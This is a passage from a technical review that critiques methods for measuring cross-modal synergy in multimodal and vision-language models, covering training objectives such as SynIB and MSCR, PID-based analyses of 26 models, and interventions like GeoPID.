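Patients with above-median interaction scores survived for a median of 33.6 months, compared with 114.0 months for the rest. Swift and colleagues rightly warn against treating this difference as a medical finding. The score is calculated from the same outputs as the model's own risk prediction, so a correlation with survival is expected.

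### Training for synergy

Several studies from 2026 add a training term meant to encourage synergy, then check whether a score rises. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* does this with a dedicated network that receives both modalities. Training rewards this network for matching the combined representation of an altered copy of the same example, and penalizes it for resembling the representation of either modality alone. A weighted sum of image and text features could meet both conditions, so the objective encourages interaction without requiring it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't strictly recover synergy in the sense of PID.

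Over 15 random seeds, this objective raised average InterSHAP by 1.54 points on UR-FUNNY and by 1.20 points on MIMIC. The MOSI and MUStARD test sets were too small for a reliable comparison. The rise on MIMIC is modest compared with the effect of the architecture, since switching from the baseline to MVAE raised InterSHAP by 5.6 points in Wenderoth and colleagues' diagnosis task.

The synergy objective also raised accuracy on MUStARD, from 65.2% to 66.0%, but accuracy can improve for reasons other than interaction between modalities. A separate objective that improves the representation of each modality alone had already raised it from 62.4% to 65.2%.

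A better test of the method uses artificial images and a rule that assigns a color to each texture, such as red to stripes. The network trains only on pairs of images in which the second has the color assigned to the first's texture. A linear classifier then uses the network's features to decide whether new pairs follow the rule. Wen and colleagues' method reached 79.1% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for an earlier method called CoMM and 50% for guessing.

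No additive score can exceed 75% on this task if all the wrong pairs are equally common. Suppose stripes go with red and dots with blue. An additive score gives the two correct pairs the same total as the two swapped pairs, because both totals contain the same four terms. It can't accept both correct pairs and reject both swapped ones, so it gets at most three of the four right. Wen and colleagues' result is above this limit, which is good evidence that their features contain an interaction. CoMM's result is far above guessing but doesn't exceed the limit, so it doesn't provide such evidence.

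### MSCR and conditional recovery

*MSCR* adds two terms to the training objective. One discourages the model from depending too heavily on either modality. The other rewards it for assigning a higher probability to the correct answer than the average of two single-modality predictors does. Both terms apply mainly to examples that neither modality handles well alone. The paper compares the method with MCR, an earlier one that only balances the modalities:

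| Dataset | InterSHAP with MCR | InterSHAP with MSCR |
|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D (actors expressing emotions) | 5.22% | 10.31% |
| AVE (events with sound) | 4.74% | 9.16% |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 12.10% | 18.21% |

These increases are larger than those of Wen and colleagues, but they probably don't reflect stronger interaction in the logits. According to the appendix, the default model multiplies each modality's features by a matrix and adds the results. On UCF101, a separate encoder processes each modality first, so the logits are exactly additive with either training method. If InterSHAP was computed on this default model, as the order of the experiments suggests, all the interaction it measures on UCF101 comes from converting logits to probabilities.

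Greater confidence alone can produce such an increase. Suppose a model with two classes has additive log-odds that start at zero, and each modality contributes the same amount:

| Log-odds from each modality | Interaction in the log-odds | InterSHAP for the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 5% |
| 1 | 0% | 15% |
| 2 | 0% | 27% |

Doubling the log-odds from 0.5 to 1 nearly triples the score, even though the model combines its inputs only by adding them. Since MSCR rewards a higher probability for the correct answer, it may well have made the model more confident. Repeating the calculation with logits would settle the question.

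The paper's second measure is conditional recovery, the share of examples that the joint model gets right among those that both single-modality predictors get wrong. It was higher with MSCR in every comparison, such as 18.35% against 10.13% on CREMA-D. In one CREMA-D run with MCR, both single-modality predictors were wrong on 17.6% of the clips. The joint model got some of these right, and they made up 1.8% of all clips.

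This measure concerns behavior and doesn't require masking. However, an additive model can recover such examples too. Suppose the correct emotion is sadness, and the two predictors assign these probabilities:

| | Anger | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Sound | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Both predictors are wrong, but their average is right.

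When a task has only two possible answers, averaging two predictors that are both wrong can't produce the right answer, because they agree on the wrong one. Random guessing would still score 50% on conditional recovery, so a joint model can improve its score just by following the two predictors less closely. On MOSI, where the task is to classify an opinion as positive or negative, conditional recovery with video and text rose from 4.85% to 34.35%, the largest increase in the paper but still below chance.

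The group of examples can also change, because each trained model's own single-modality predictors determine which examples it includes. The smallest counts that would give the MOSI percentages are 5 out of 103 clips and 45 out of 131. On a test set of 686 clips, 40 more correct answers would raise accuracy by 5.8 points, but average accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. So either the joint model got worse on other clips, or MSCR's single-modality predictors failed on clips that the joint model would have gotten right anyway. Using the same separately trained predictors for both joint models would rule out the second possibility.

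The paper also replaces the additive module with a Transformer that can learn interactions. Conditional recovery was again higher with MSCR, at 21.39% compared with 15.66% on CREMA-D and 22.63% compared with 16.41% on UCF101. An InterSHAP comparison would be informative for these models, but the paper reports InterSHAP only for the earlier experiment.

### SynIB

*SynIB* penalizes a model for being confident when part of its input is missing. Besides the usual loss for the complete input, each training step includes a penalty for every modality in turn. For the first modality, the objective is

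$$-\log q(y\mid x_1,x_2) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid \tilde{x}_1,x_2)\,\|\,r\big)$$

Here $q$ is the model's predicted distribution, $\tilde{x}_1$ is a masked version of the first modality, and $r$ is a fixed reference distribution. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the prediction is from the reference, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The masking can be random or learned. Learned masking keeps the features that a single-modality predictor relies on and masks the rest, so any remaining confidence comes from single-modality clues.

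The strongest evidence comes from an artificial dataset in which 45% of the examples have information unique to one modality, 45% have redundant information and 10% require an XOR of the two modalities. Ordinary training reached 94.4% accuracy overall but only 50% on the XOR examples, no better than guessing. With the penalty, accuracy on the XOR examples was 87% for random masking and 89% for learned masking. The 75% limit for additive scores also applies to a balanced XOR, so the networks trained with the penalty must have learned to combine the bits.

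The experiment also suggests why ordinary training fails. The network's error on the XOR examples fell to zero in training but rose on new examples, so it was memorizing the training examples instead of learning the rule. The XOR examples produced a strong training signal that did not conflict with the signals from other examples. Memorization could also explain some of Hessel and Lee's results, since several of their datasets had a few thousand examples or fewer.

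In a second artificial task, all examples required XOR, but during training one modality also contained a shortcut to the answer. On test data without the shortcut, the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network fell to chance as the shortcut became more reliable in training. Both kinds of masking made the network more robust.

The acted recordings relabeled as ironic are a more realistic test because their sound and picture convey contradictory emotions by design. At an irony rate of 0.5, SynIB had an F1 of 21.7 on the ironic clips, compared with 17.6 for MCR, the strongest of the other methods. The improvement is consistent across irony rates, but recognition of the ironic clips remains poor.

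For existing datasets, the paper defines a synergy subset, the test examples that every single-modality model gets wrong. The table compares SynIB with learned masking to the best other method:

| Dataset | Share of examples in the subset | Change on the subset | Change on the whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 26.5% | +3.0 points | +0.3 points |
| MUStARD | 12.7% | +7.8 points | +3.8 points |
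| UR-FUNNY | 11.6% | +3.6 points | −0.9 points |

This subset is the same for all methods, which avoids one of the problems with conditional recovery. But a model can still get these examples right by guessing, and some may be mislabeled.

The largest gain is also the least certain. The paper draws no firm conclusions from MOSI because the MOSI subset has only 17 examples. If its MUStARD test set has the 138 examples that Wen and colleagues used, the MUStARD subset also has about 17, and a gain of 7.8 points corresponds to between one and two examples.

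The paper doesn't divide the trained models' information into redundancy, uniqueness and synergy, which it lists as a limitation. Its results on existing datasets are therefore evidence of better performance on difficult examples, but they don't measure interaction.

### Learning the components separately

In *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) build separate components for redundancy, uniqueness and synergy into the model. Their method, DMIL, divides each modality's features into a part that predicts the answer by itself and a remainder. It then splits the predictive parts of both modalities into shared and unique information, and combines the remainders into a synergy component. Another network sets the weight of each component for each example.

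In artificial data that mixes redundant, unique and XOR-like examples, averaging separately trained models worked well for redundant data but poorly for XOR-like data. Training one model on both modalities had the opposite strengths. DMIL did best across the mixtures. Results on real data, in percent accuracy, look different:

| Dataset | One joint model | Separate models combined | DMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
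| CREMA-D | 72.6 | 74.9 | 77.0 |
| Kinetics-Sounds (actions with sound) | 85.1 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| UCF101 | 79.3 | 83.6 | 85.0 |
| MOSEI | 79.4 | 79.2 | 81.1 |

On three of these four datasets, combining models trained separately on each modality beat joint training, although separate models can't learn interactions between modalities. This supports Hessel and Lee's finding that on many datasets, using each modality well matters more than modeling their interactions. DMIL's advantage over the joint model may therefore come partly from better use of single modalities.

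Yang and colleagues test synergy directly by counting the examples that the multimodal model gets right and both single-modality models get wrong, as a percentage of all examples. The joint model scored 9.48% on VQA 2.0 and 7.53% on CLEVR, while DMIL scored 11.44% and 9.69%. The separate models combined scored exactly zero on both datasets, which suggests that the questions had only two possible answers.

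If so, guessing could produce similar numbers. When both single-modality models fail on 20% of yes-or-no questions, a coin toss gets half of these right and scores 10%. The paper doesn't report how often both models failed, so it's unclear whether either method did better than guessing. On CLEVR, DMIL's overall accuracy rose by only 0.4 points while its synergy count rose by 2.2. If the single-modality models were the same in both comparisons, DMIL lost about 1.7 points on questions that at least one of them could answer.

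### Why a rising score is weak evidence

Papers that train for synergy often present a higher score as evidence that the training method works. The higher score is also evidence that the score measures interaction, but only if the training really increased interaction, and the score is usually the main evidence that it did. If the score had stayed the same, the training method might have failed, or the score might have missed a real increase.

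SynIB's objective and the InterSHAP score may also share weaknesses, because SynIB's penalty pushes a model toward an uninformative prediction whenever a modality is masked, and InterSHAP counts this as interaction. Suppose an image and a text each reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question. A model trained with a strong penalty might give the correct answer a probability of 1 when both are present and 0.5 when either is masked. Its InterSHAP score would be 100%, although the task requires no interaction and the model has only become worse at handling missing inputs.

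A network could even learn to detect the masking itself. It would make uncertain predictions whenever it detected the noise used in training, and treat complete inputs exactly as before. Its InterSHAP score would rise if InterSHAP masked inputs with the same kind of noise. Masking with real values from other examples would reveal the problem, because the network would not detect that kind of masking.

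Two control experiments could separate these explanations. The first multiplies a trained classifier's logits by a positive constant, which changes its confidence but not its answers. If this raises the score about as much as the synergy objective does, the objective's effect may be due to confidence. The second trains a classifier with the objective on data where one modality is pure noise. This data contains no real synergy, so a higher score would show that the objective can raise the score without helping the model learn anything from the combination of modalities.

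These studies can support narrower claims even without a known answer. A large drop under EMAP shows that a classifier's accuracy depends on interaction, as it did for LXMERT on VQA 2.0. Repeated training runs with the same masking and output scale can show that an objective changes a score, as those by Wen and colleagues did. To show that the change is an increase in interaction, researchers need to calculate the score on networks that have solved a task no additive model can solve, such as the XOR examples in *SynIB*.

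## Measurements in large vision-language models

Researchers usually study large vision-language models by masking inputs or examining the internal states of finished models, and rarely retrain them. The largest such study, *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026), covers 26 open models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters.

They used four multiple-choice benchmarks. MMBench tests general visual reasoning, POPE asks whether an object is in a picture, Reefknot asks how objects in a picture relate to each other, and PMC-VQA contains medical questions. For each model and benchmark, the procedure was:

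1. Average the embeddings of all image tokens into one list of numbers and those of all text tokens into another. These are the two sources.
2. Run the model on the complete input and record its score for each answer option.
3. Run it again with noise in place of the text embeddings, and once more with noise in place of the image embeddings. In each dimension, the noise has the same mean and variance as the real embeddings.
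4. Rescale the scores so that they add up to 1. If they added up to less than 0.3 beforehand, give every option the same probability.
5. Average the probabilities over all questions to get the overall distribution of answers.
6. Estimate the information components with BATCH, which searches for the least informative way of pairing the images and texts.

The target is the model's own answer. The correct answers serve only to calculate accuracy.

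### Synergy, accuracy and removing the image

Redundancy and information unique to the image were usually small, so the main contrast was between synergy and information unique to the text. Synergy's share was larger on MMBench and POPE than on Reefknot and PMC-VQA. Xiu and colleagues call the first two benchmarks synergy-driven and the other two knowledge-driven, but they stress that these labels describe how the models behave, not what the questions require. Reefknot, for example, includes a question about how a car and a window in a photo are related, which a person would have to see the photo to answer.

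They then ranked the 26 models by each quantity. They also removed the image entirely, without adding noise, and measured how much accuracy fell. The rank correlations were:

| Benchmark | Synergy and accuracy | Unique to text and accuracy | Total information and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| POPE | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
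| Reefknot | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

On POPE, accuracy correlated with synergy but hardly at all with total information, so the better models did not simply give more confident or more varied answers. Xiu and colleagues conclude that language information becomes more predictive of accuracy on the knowledge-driven benchmarks. It is more predictive there than on MMBench and POPE, but it is never more predictive than synergy.

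If the 26 models were independent, the 95% intervals for these correlations would run from about 0.5 to 0.9 for MMBench and from just below 0 to 0.65 for Reefknot. The actual uncertainty is larger because the models come from only 11 families, and models in the same family share training data and design.

The answer format can also create a correlation between accuracy and synergy. An answer counts as correct only if its first token is the correct option, but InstructBLIP and Fuyu, two older model families in the sample, tend to reply in free text. Such replies lower a model's accuracy, and if the model also gives the options low scores, step 4 replaces its predictions with equal probabilities, which lowers its synergy. If three models ranked last on both measures for this reason, removing them would lower the correlation from 0.75 to about 0.64 among the remaining 23.

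The image-removal check is useful because it uses correct answers and a different kind of masking. It supports the claim that models with higher synergy depend more on the image, but a drop in accuracy without the image can't show that they combine the image with the text. More accurate models also have more accuracy to lose, which could explain part of the correlation.

### What the noise-masked predictions measure

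Noise keeps the embeddings on a familiar scale, but a sequence of random embeddings is still unlike any real image or question. Xiu and colleagues acknowledge that their components depend on this form of masking, but what the masking removes is a larger problem.

Replacing the text with noise also removes the answer options. For the question about what shoes a man is wearing, Zhang and colleagues counted the information as unique to the image, because people who see the options can answer from the photo alone. But the model has to answer with a letter, and without the text it can't know whether black leather boots are option A or option C. The same information therefore counts as synergy, even if the model only recognizes the shoes and finds them in the list.

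In a Reefknot example from the paper, all four models shown gave each option a probability of 0.25 when noise replaced the text. If this happens throughout a benchmark, the image alone provides no information, and synergy becomes

$$S = I(\text{image},\text{text};Y) - I(\text{text};Y)$$

This is the information gained by adding the image to the text. It's closely related to the accuracy lost by removing the image, so some correlation between the two is built in.

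A robustness test supports the same conclusion. Xiu and colleagues summarized the embeddings by their mean, their maximum or the last hidden state. For each of two Qwen2.5-VL models, synergy on MMBench was the same to three decimal places with all three methods. They interpret this as stability, but it also suggests that the embeddings had almost no influence on the estimate, which would then depend only on the three sets of predictions.

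The text-only predictions have a different problem. Liang and colleagues trained their single-modality classifiers to predict the target. A vision-language model that receives noise instead of an image has had no such training, and it may confidently give an answer that it would abandon on seeing the image. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, which uses nearly the same pipeline, prints the formula for the text's information about one question:

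$$\sum_y p(y\mid \text{text})\log\frac{p(y\mid \text{text})}{\bar p(y)}$$

Here $\bar p(y)$ is the average probability of answer $y$ when the model has both inputs. The formula gives a higher value to a confident text-only prediction whether or not it matches the model's final answer.

Suppose a model chooses among four equally common answers and is always certain. Without the image it is also certain, but it always picks one of the three answers that it would reject after seeing the image:

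| | Information from the text | Added by the image |
|---|---|---|
| According to the formula | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| According to how well the text-only guess predicts the final answer | 0.42 bits | 1.58 bits |

The guess only rules out one of four options, so the image does most of the work, but the formula gives it no credit.

One of Xiu and colleagues' examples fits this pattern. When asked to identify Massachusetts on a map, a Gemma3 model favored Vermont without the image but answered correctly with it. The analysis assigned this example high language-unique information and no synergy. Xiu and colleagues interpret this as the image overriding a language bias without fusion of the two modalities. A simpler explanation is that the estimate counted a confident wrong guess as information about the right answer.

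The formula also gives wrong results when a prediction is completely uncertain. If a model's answers average 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over the four options, the formula assigns 0.18 bits to a constant prediction of 25% each, although a constant can't provide any information. This may explain why the Reefknot example lists 0.57 and 0.60 of vision-unique information for two models whose vision-only predictions were uniform.

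A fairer test would keep the options and instructions and mask only the question. Researchers could also train a small classifier to predict the model's final answers from its masked predictions. A confident but misleading guess would then count only as much as it helps predict the final answer.

### Model families and sizes

Xiu and colleagues found that families kept their relative positions across the benchmarks. InternVL and Qwen models had more synergy, while Gemma3 and Cambrian models had more information unique to the text. Four models from their robustness tests illustrate the range:

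| Model | Synergy on MMBench | Unique to text on PMC-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.09 | 0.89 |
| Cambrian-34B | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.17 | 1.86 |

Gemma3-4B stands out in both columns. Cambrian-34B fits the label "language-centric" less well, because its text-unique information on PMC-VQA is close to that of the smaller Qwen model. The differences may also partly reflect the models' confidence. A family that becomes uncertain when noise replaces the image will appear to rely on fusion, while one that stays confident will appear to rely on language.

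Comparing models of different sizes within a family removes some of the differences in design and training. Xiu and colleagues made ten such comparisons on MMBench and POPE, two in each of five families. Synergy's share rose with model size in nine. The rank correlation between the change in accuracy and the change in synergy's share works out to 0.65, against −0.42 for the text-unique share. One exception is Qwen2-VL, whose accuracy rose by 5.7 points from 2 to 7 billion parameters while synergy's share rose by only 0.6 points.

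Even these comparisons can't establish that synergy causes accuracy, since a larger model differs in many other ways. Xiu and colleagues describe their results as associations, and they add in their conference slides that higher accuracy doesn't necessarily imply stronger fusion.

### Layers and training stages

To see where synergy arises, Xiu and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output layer to the hidden states of earlier layers. Information about the answer appeared in the middle and later layers. Text-unique information usually peaked in the second-to-last layer, then fell sharply in the last layer as synergy jumped.

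They call this a shared pattern, but the evidence for it comes from few models. Of the six they selected, two gave no meaningful intermediate predictions, and a third, InternVL3-2B, did not show the final drop in text-unique information. The last-layer jump could also come from the logit lens, because earlier layers may already contain the combined information in a form that the output layer can't decode.

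They also retrained LLaVA-1.5 and measured it at four points in each of its two training stages. The first stage trains only the module that connects the image encoder to the language model. The second, visual instruction tuning, also trains the language model. Synergy stayed negligible in the first stage and rose in the second. The largest component became synergy in the 7-billion-parameter version and text-unique information in the 13-billion-parameter version.

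The cause of the rise is unclear. Text-unique information was also negligible throughout the first stage, even though the language model could already read text. This suggests that the model was not yet assigning much probability to the answer options, so the threshold in step 4 may have removed any information present. Instruction tuning teaches a model both to use images and to answer in the requested form. Reporting the options' total score at each checkpoint would show how much of the rise comes from the answer format.

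*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* criticizes the threshold for a related reason. Under a hard threshold of 0.3, a prediction with a total of 0.31 stays unchanged, while one with 0.29 becomes uniform. For its video and audio experiments, the paper instead shifts predictions gradually toward uniform as the total falls. It also repeats the image-and-text analysis with 20 models, including Qwen3-VL, on six benchmarks and finds broadly the same patterns. Because this repeat uses the same kind of noise, the same estimator and a hard threshold, it shows that the results are reproducible but doesn't test these choices.

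### Why other studies find less synergy

Several studies of similar models report little synergy. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, followed the components through the layers of two LLaVA models. Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, measured six models on six benchmarks. Their sources and targets differ from those of the 26-model study:

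| Study | Sources | Target | How it isolates a modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiu and colleagues | Image and text inputs | Model's answer | Noise replaces the other input |
| *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* | Video and audio inputs | Model's answer | Noise replaces the other stream, and the question stays |
| Wu and colleagues | Hidden states at image and question positions | Correct answer or its score | Uses each group of states alone |
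| Amit and colleagues | Clusters of image and text embeddings | Clusters of output embeddings | Uses each group of clusters alone |

The video and audio experiments show that the measurements depend heavily on whether the model keeps the question when a modality is removed. On the questions written to require both streams, synergy made up only 10% to 13% of the information in three models. A model that sees the video and the question can often give an answer, so information can count as unique to video. In the 26-model study, removing the text also removes the question, so almost nothing can count as unique to the image. The two results are compatible because they measure different things.

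The same caution about confident guesses applies to the audio results. Information unique to audio was between 0.55 and 0.65 on these questions, but removing the audio lowered accuracy by only 1.6 to 4 points.

#### How vision becomes language

Wu and colleagues report that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, information unique to language made up about 82% of the total at the last layer, and information unique to vision made up about 6%. They give synergy as below 2% in their abstract, but in their detailed results it averages 1.28 of 22.28 bits (5.7%) and exceeds 2% in all six tasks.

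A model can produce this result while still using the image. In LLaVA, the image comes before the question and each position can draw only on earlier positions, so information can flow from the image positions to the question positions but not back. Suppose the image and the question each contain one bit and the answer is their XOR. At the input, the information about the answer is 1 bit of synergy. Once a layer has computed the XOR and stored it at a question position, that position alone provides the whole bit, which now counts as unique to language even though the model combined both inputs to get it.

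Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that the model translates visual evidence into its language representation, a process they call modal transduction. To test this, they blocked the question positions in LLaVA-1.6-7B from attending to the image. They predicted that vision-unique information, synergy and the total would all rise, but all three rose in only two of the six tasks.

Blocking the path changed the language-unique part by between −3% and +10%, and increased it in three tasks. This is harder to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' account, because the language-unique part should have fallen sharply if it consisted largely of translated visual evidence. They suggest that later layers compensated, but those layers can't restore visual evidence to question positions that no longer have access to it.

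The estimates are also doubtful. The paper describes the target as the task label in one place and as the score of the correct answer in another. For a label, 22 bits would require more than 4 million possible answers. For a single score, it would require a correlation within a trillionth of 1. The printed formula also sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two modalities' information, which forces at least one unique part to be zero, yet both are well above zero in two tasks. Wu and colleagues advise caution about absolute values but consider the order of the components reliable. The close agreement between the two LLaVA models suggests that the order is reproducible, but the same estimator was used for both.

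#### A contribution score without synergy

Amit and colleagues conclude that modality contributions are persistently unbalanced because of low synergy. Their contribution score doesn't include synergy, however. It is one modality's unique information divided by the sum of both unique parts:

$$C_i = \frac{U_i}{U_1+U_2}$$

Low synergy doesn't imply an imbalance between modalities either. In the task about the color and size of shirts, both modalities contribute equally, but synergy is zero under the definition used in the paper.

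An earlier preprint by Amit and colleagues (2025) describes the method and applies it to four models. The text's contribution was between 49% and 65% on every benchmark. In an artificial test, the contributions were about 50% both for adding two numbers and for multiplying them, so the score can't distinguish an additive model from one in which the inputs interact.

Some results also cast doubt on what it measures. Adding noise to the images raised the image's contribution from 42.6% to 44.9%. The preprint suggests that the model adapts to the altered input. But the target is the output embedding rather than the answer, so any noise that reaches the output could count as information from the image. The worked examples also don't match the formula. For the question "Who is wearing the dress?", applying the formula to the listed unique parts gives the text a contribution of 24%, but the preprint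 lists 57%.

The preprint's layer-by-layer results show that synergy isn't always low, even with this method. In SmolVLM, which has 500 million parameters, synergy was 0.25 to 0.48 bits, compared with 0.57 to 0.85 bits of information unique to text.

### Interventions

Changing a model and observing its accuracy can provide stronger evidence than comparing finished models. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* does this by tripling the training weight of examples where combining image and text makes the model more certain but estimated synergy is low, and halving the weight of examples where the text dominates.

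After this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64.3% on the MMStar benchmark, compared with 62.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 63.0% when examples were chosen by how much the model depended on the image. Synergy's share rose from 67.5% to 73.9%. The method therefore selects useful examples, but the paper notes that accuracy and synergy rising together doesn't prove that synergy caused the gain in accuracy. In Gemma3-12B, synergy barely changed and accuracy on MMStar fell from 56.2% to 54.3%.

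In *GEOPID*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) intervene on a trained model without further training. They find directions in the hidden states that vary across image tokens but lie outside the main directions of the text tokens. In one layer, they multiply only the image tokens' components along these directions by $1+\alpha$. For each of 22 models and 14 benchmarks, they choose the layer and $\alpha$ using 100 labeled questions and test on other questions.

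They report an average relative gain in accuracy of 7.63%, but most of it comes from three ViGoRL models, which were trained to reason about specific image locations. In the detailed results, gains average about 30% for these three models and 1.6% for the other 19. Accuracy rose most, by 9.6 points, on questions that require both image and text. It also rose by 3.5 points on questions that can be answered from the text alone, so better use of visual evidence probably isn't the only cause.

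The intervention shows that these directions affect the answers, but it doesn't validate the method's measure of synergy, which differs from PID's. Kim and colleagues take the part of the last token's hidden state that lies outside the main image and text directions. They measure how much information this part carries about the correct answer, then subtract the average obtained with mismatched images. The matching image would also help a model that needs only the image, so the difference can be positive even if the model doesn't combine image and text.

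The ratio of synergy to total information was nearly the same for questions that require looking at the image (3.56) and questions that require combining the image with substantial information from the text (3.55). Synergy alone is more than three times the total, so the components aren't shares of the total information.

### Coverage of current models

GeoPID, from October 2026, is the most recent of these studies. It covers models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the newest general-purpose one is Qwen3-VL-8B. None of the studies decomposes the answers of a leading closed model, because their methods require embeddings or hidden states that outside researchers can't access.

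Researchers can still measure an interaction effect in a closed model through its answers. They could pair the real image or one from another example with the real question or another question, keeping the answer options fixed. Running each of the four combinations repeatedly would let them estimate the probability of a particular answer in each case and calculate the second difference from those probabilities. Unlike removing the image, this could distinguish a model that combines the image with the question from one that recognizes the right option from the image alone.
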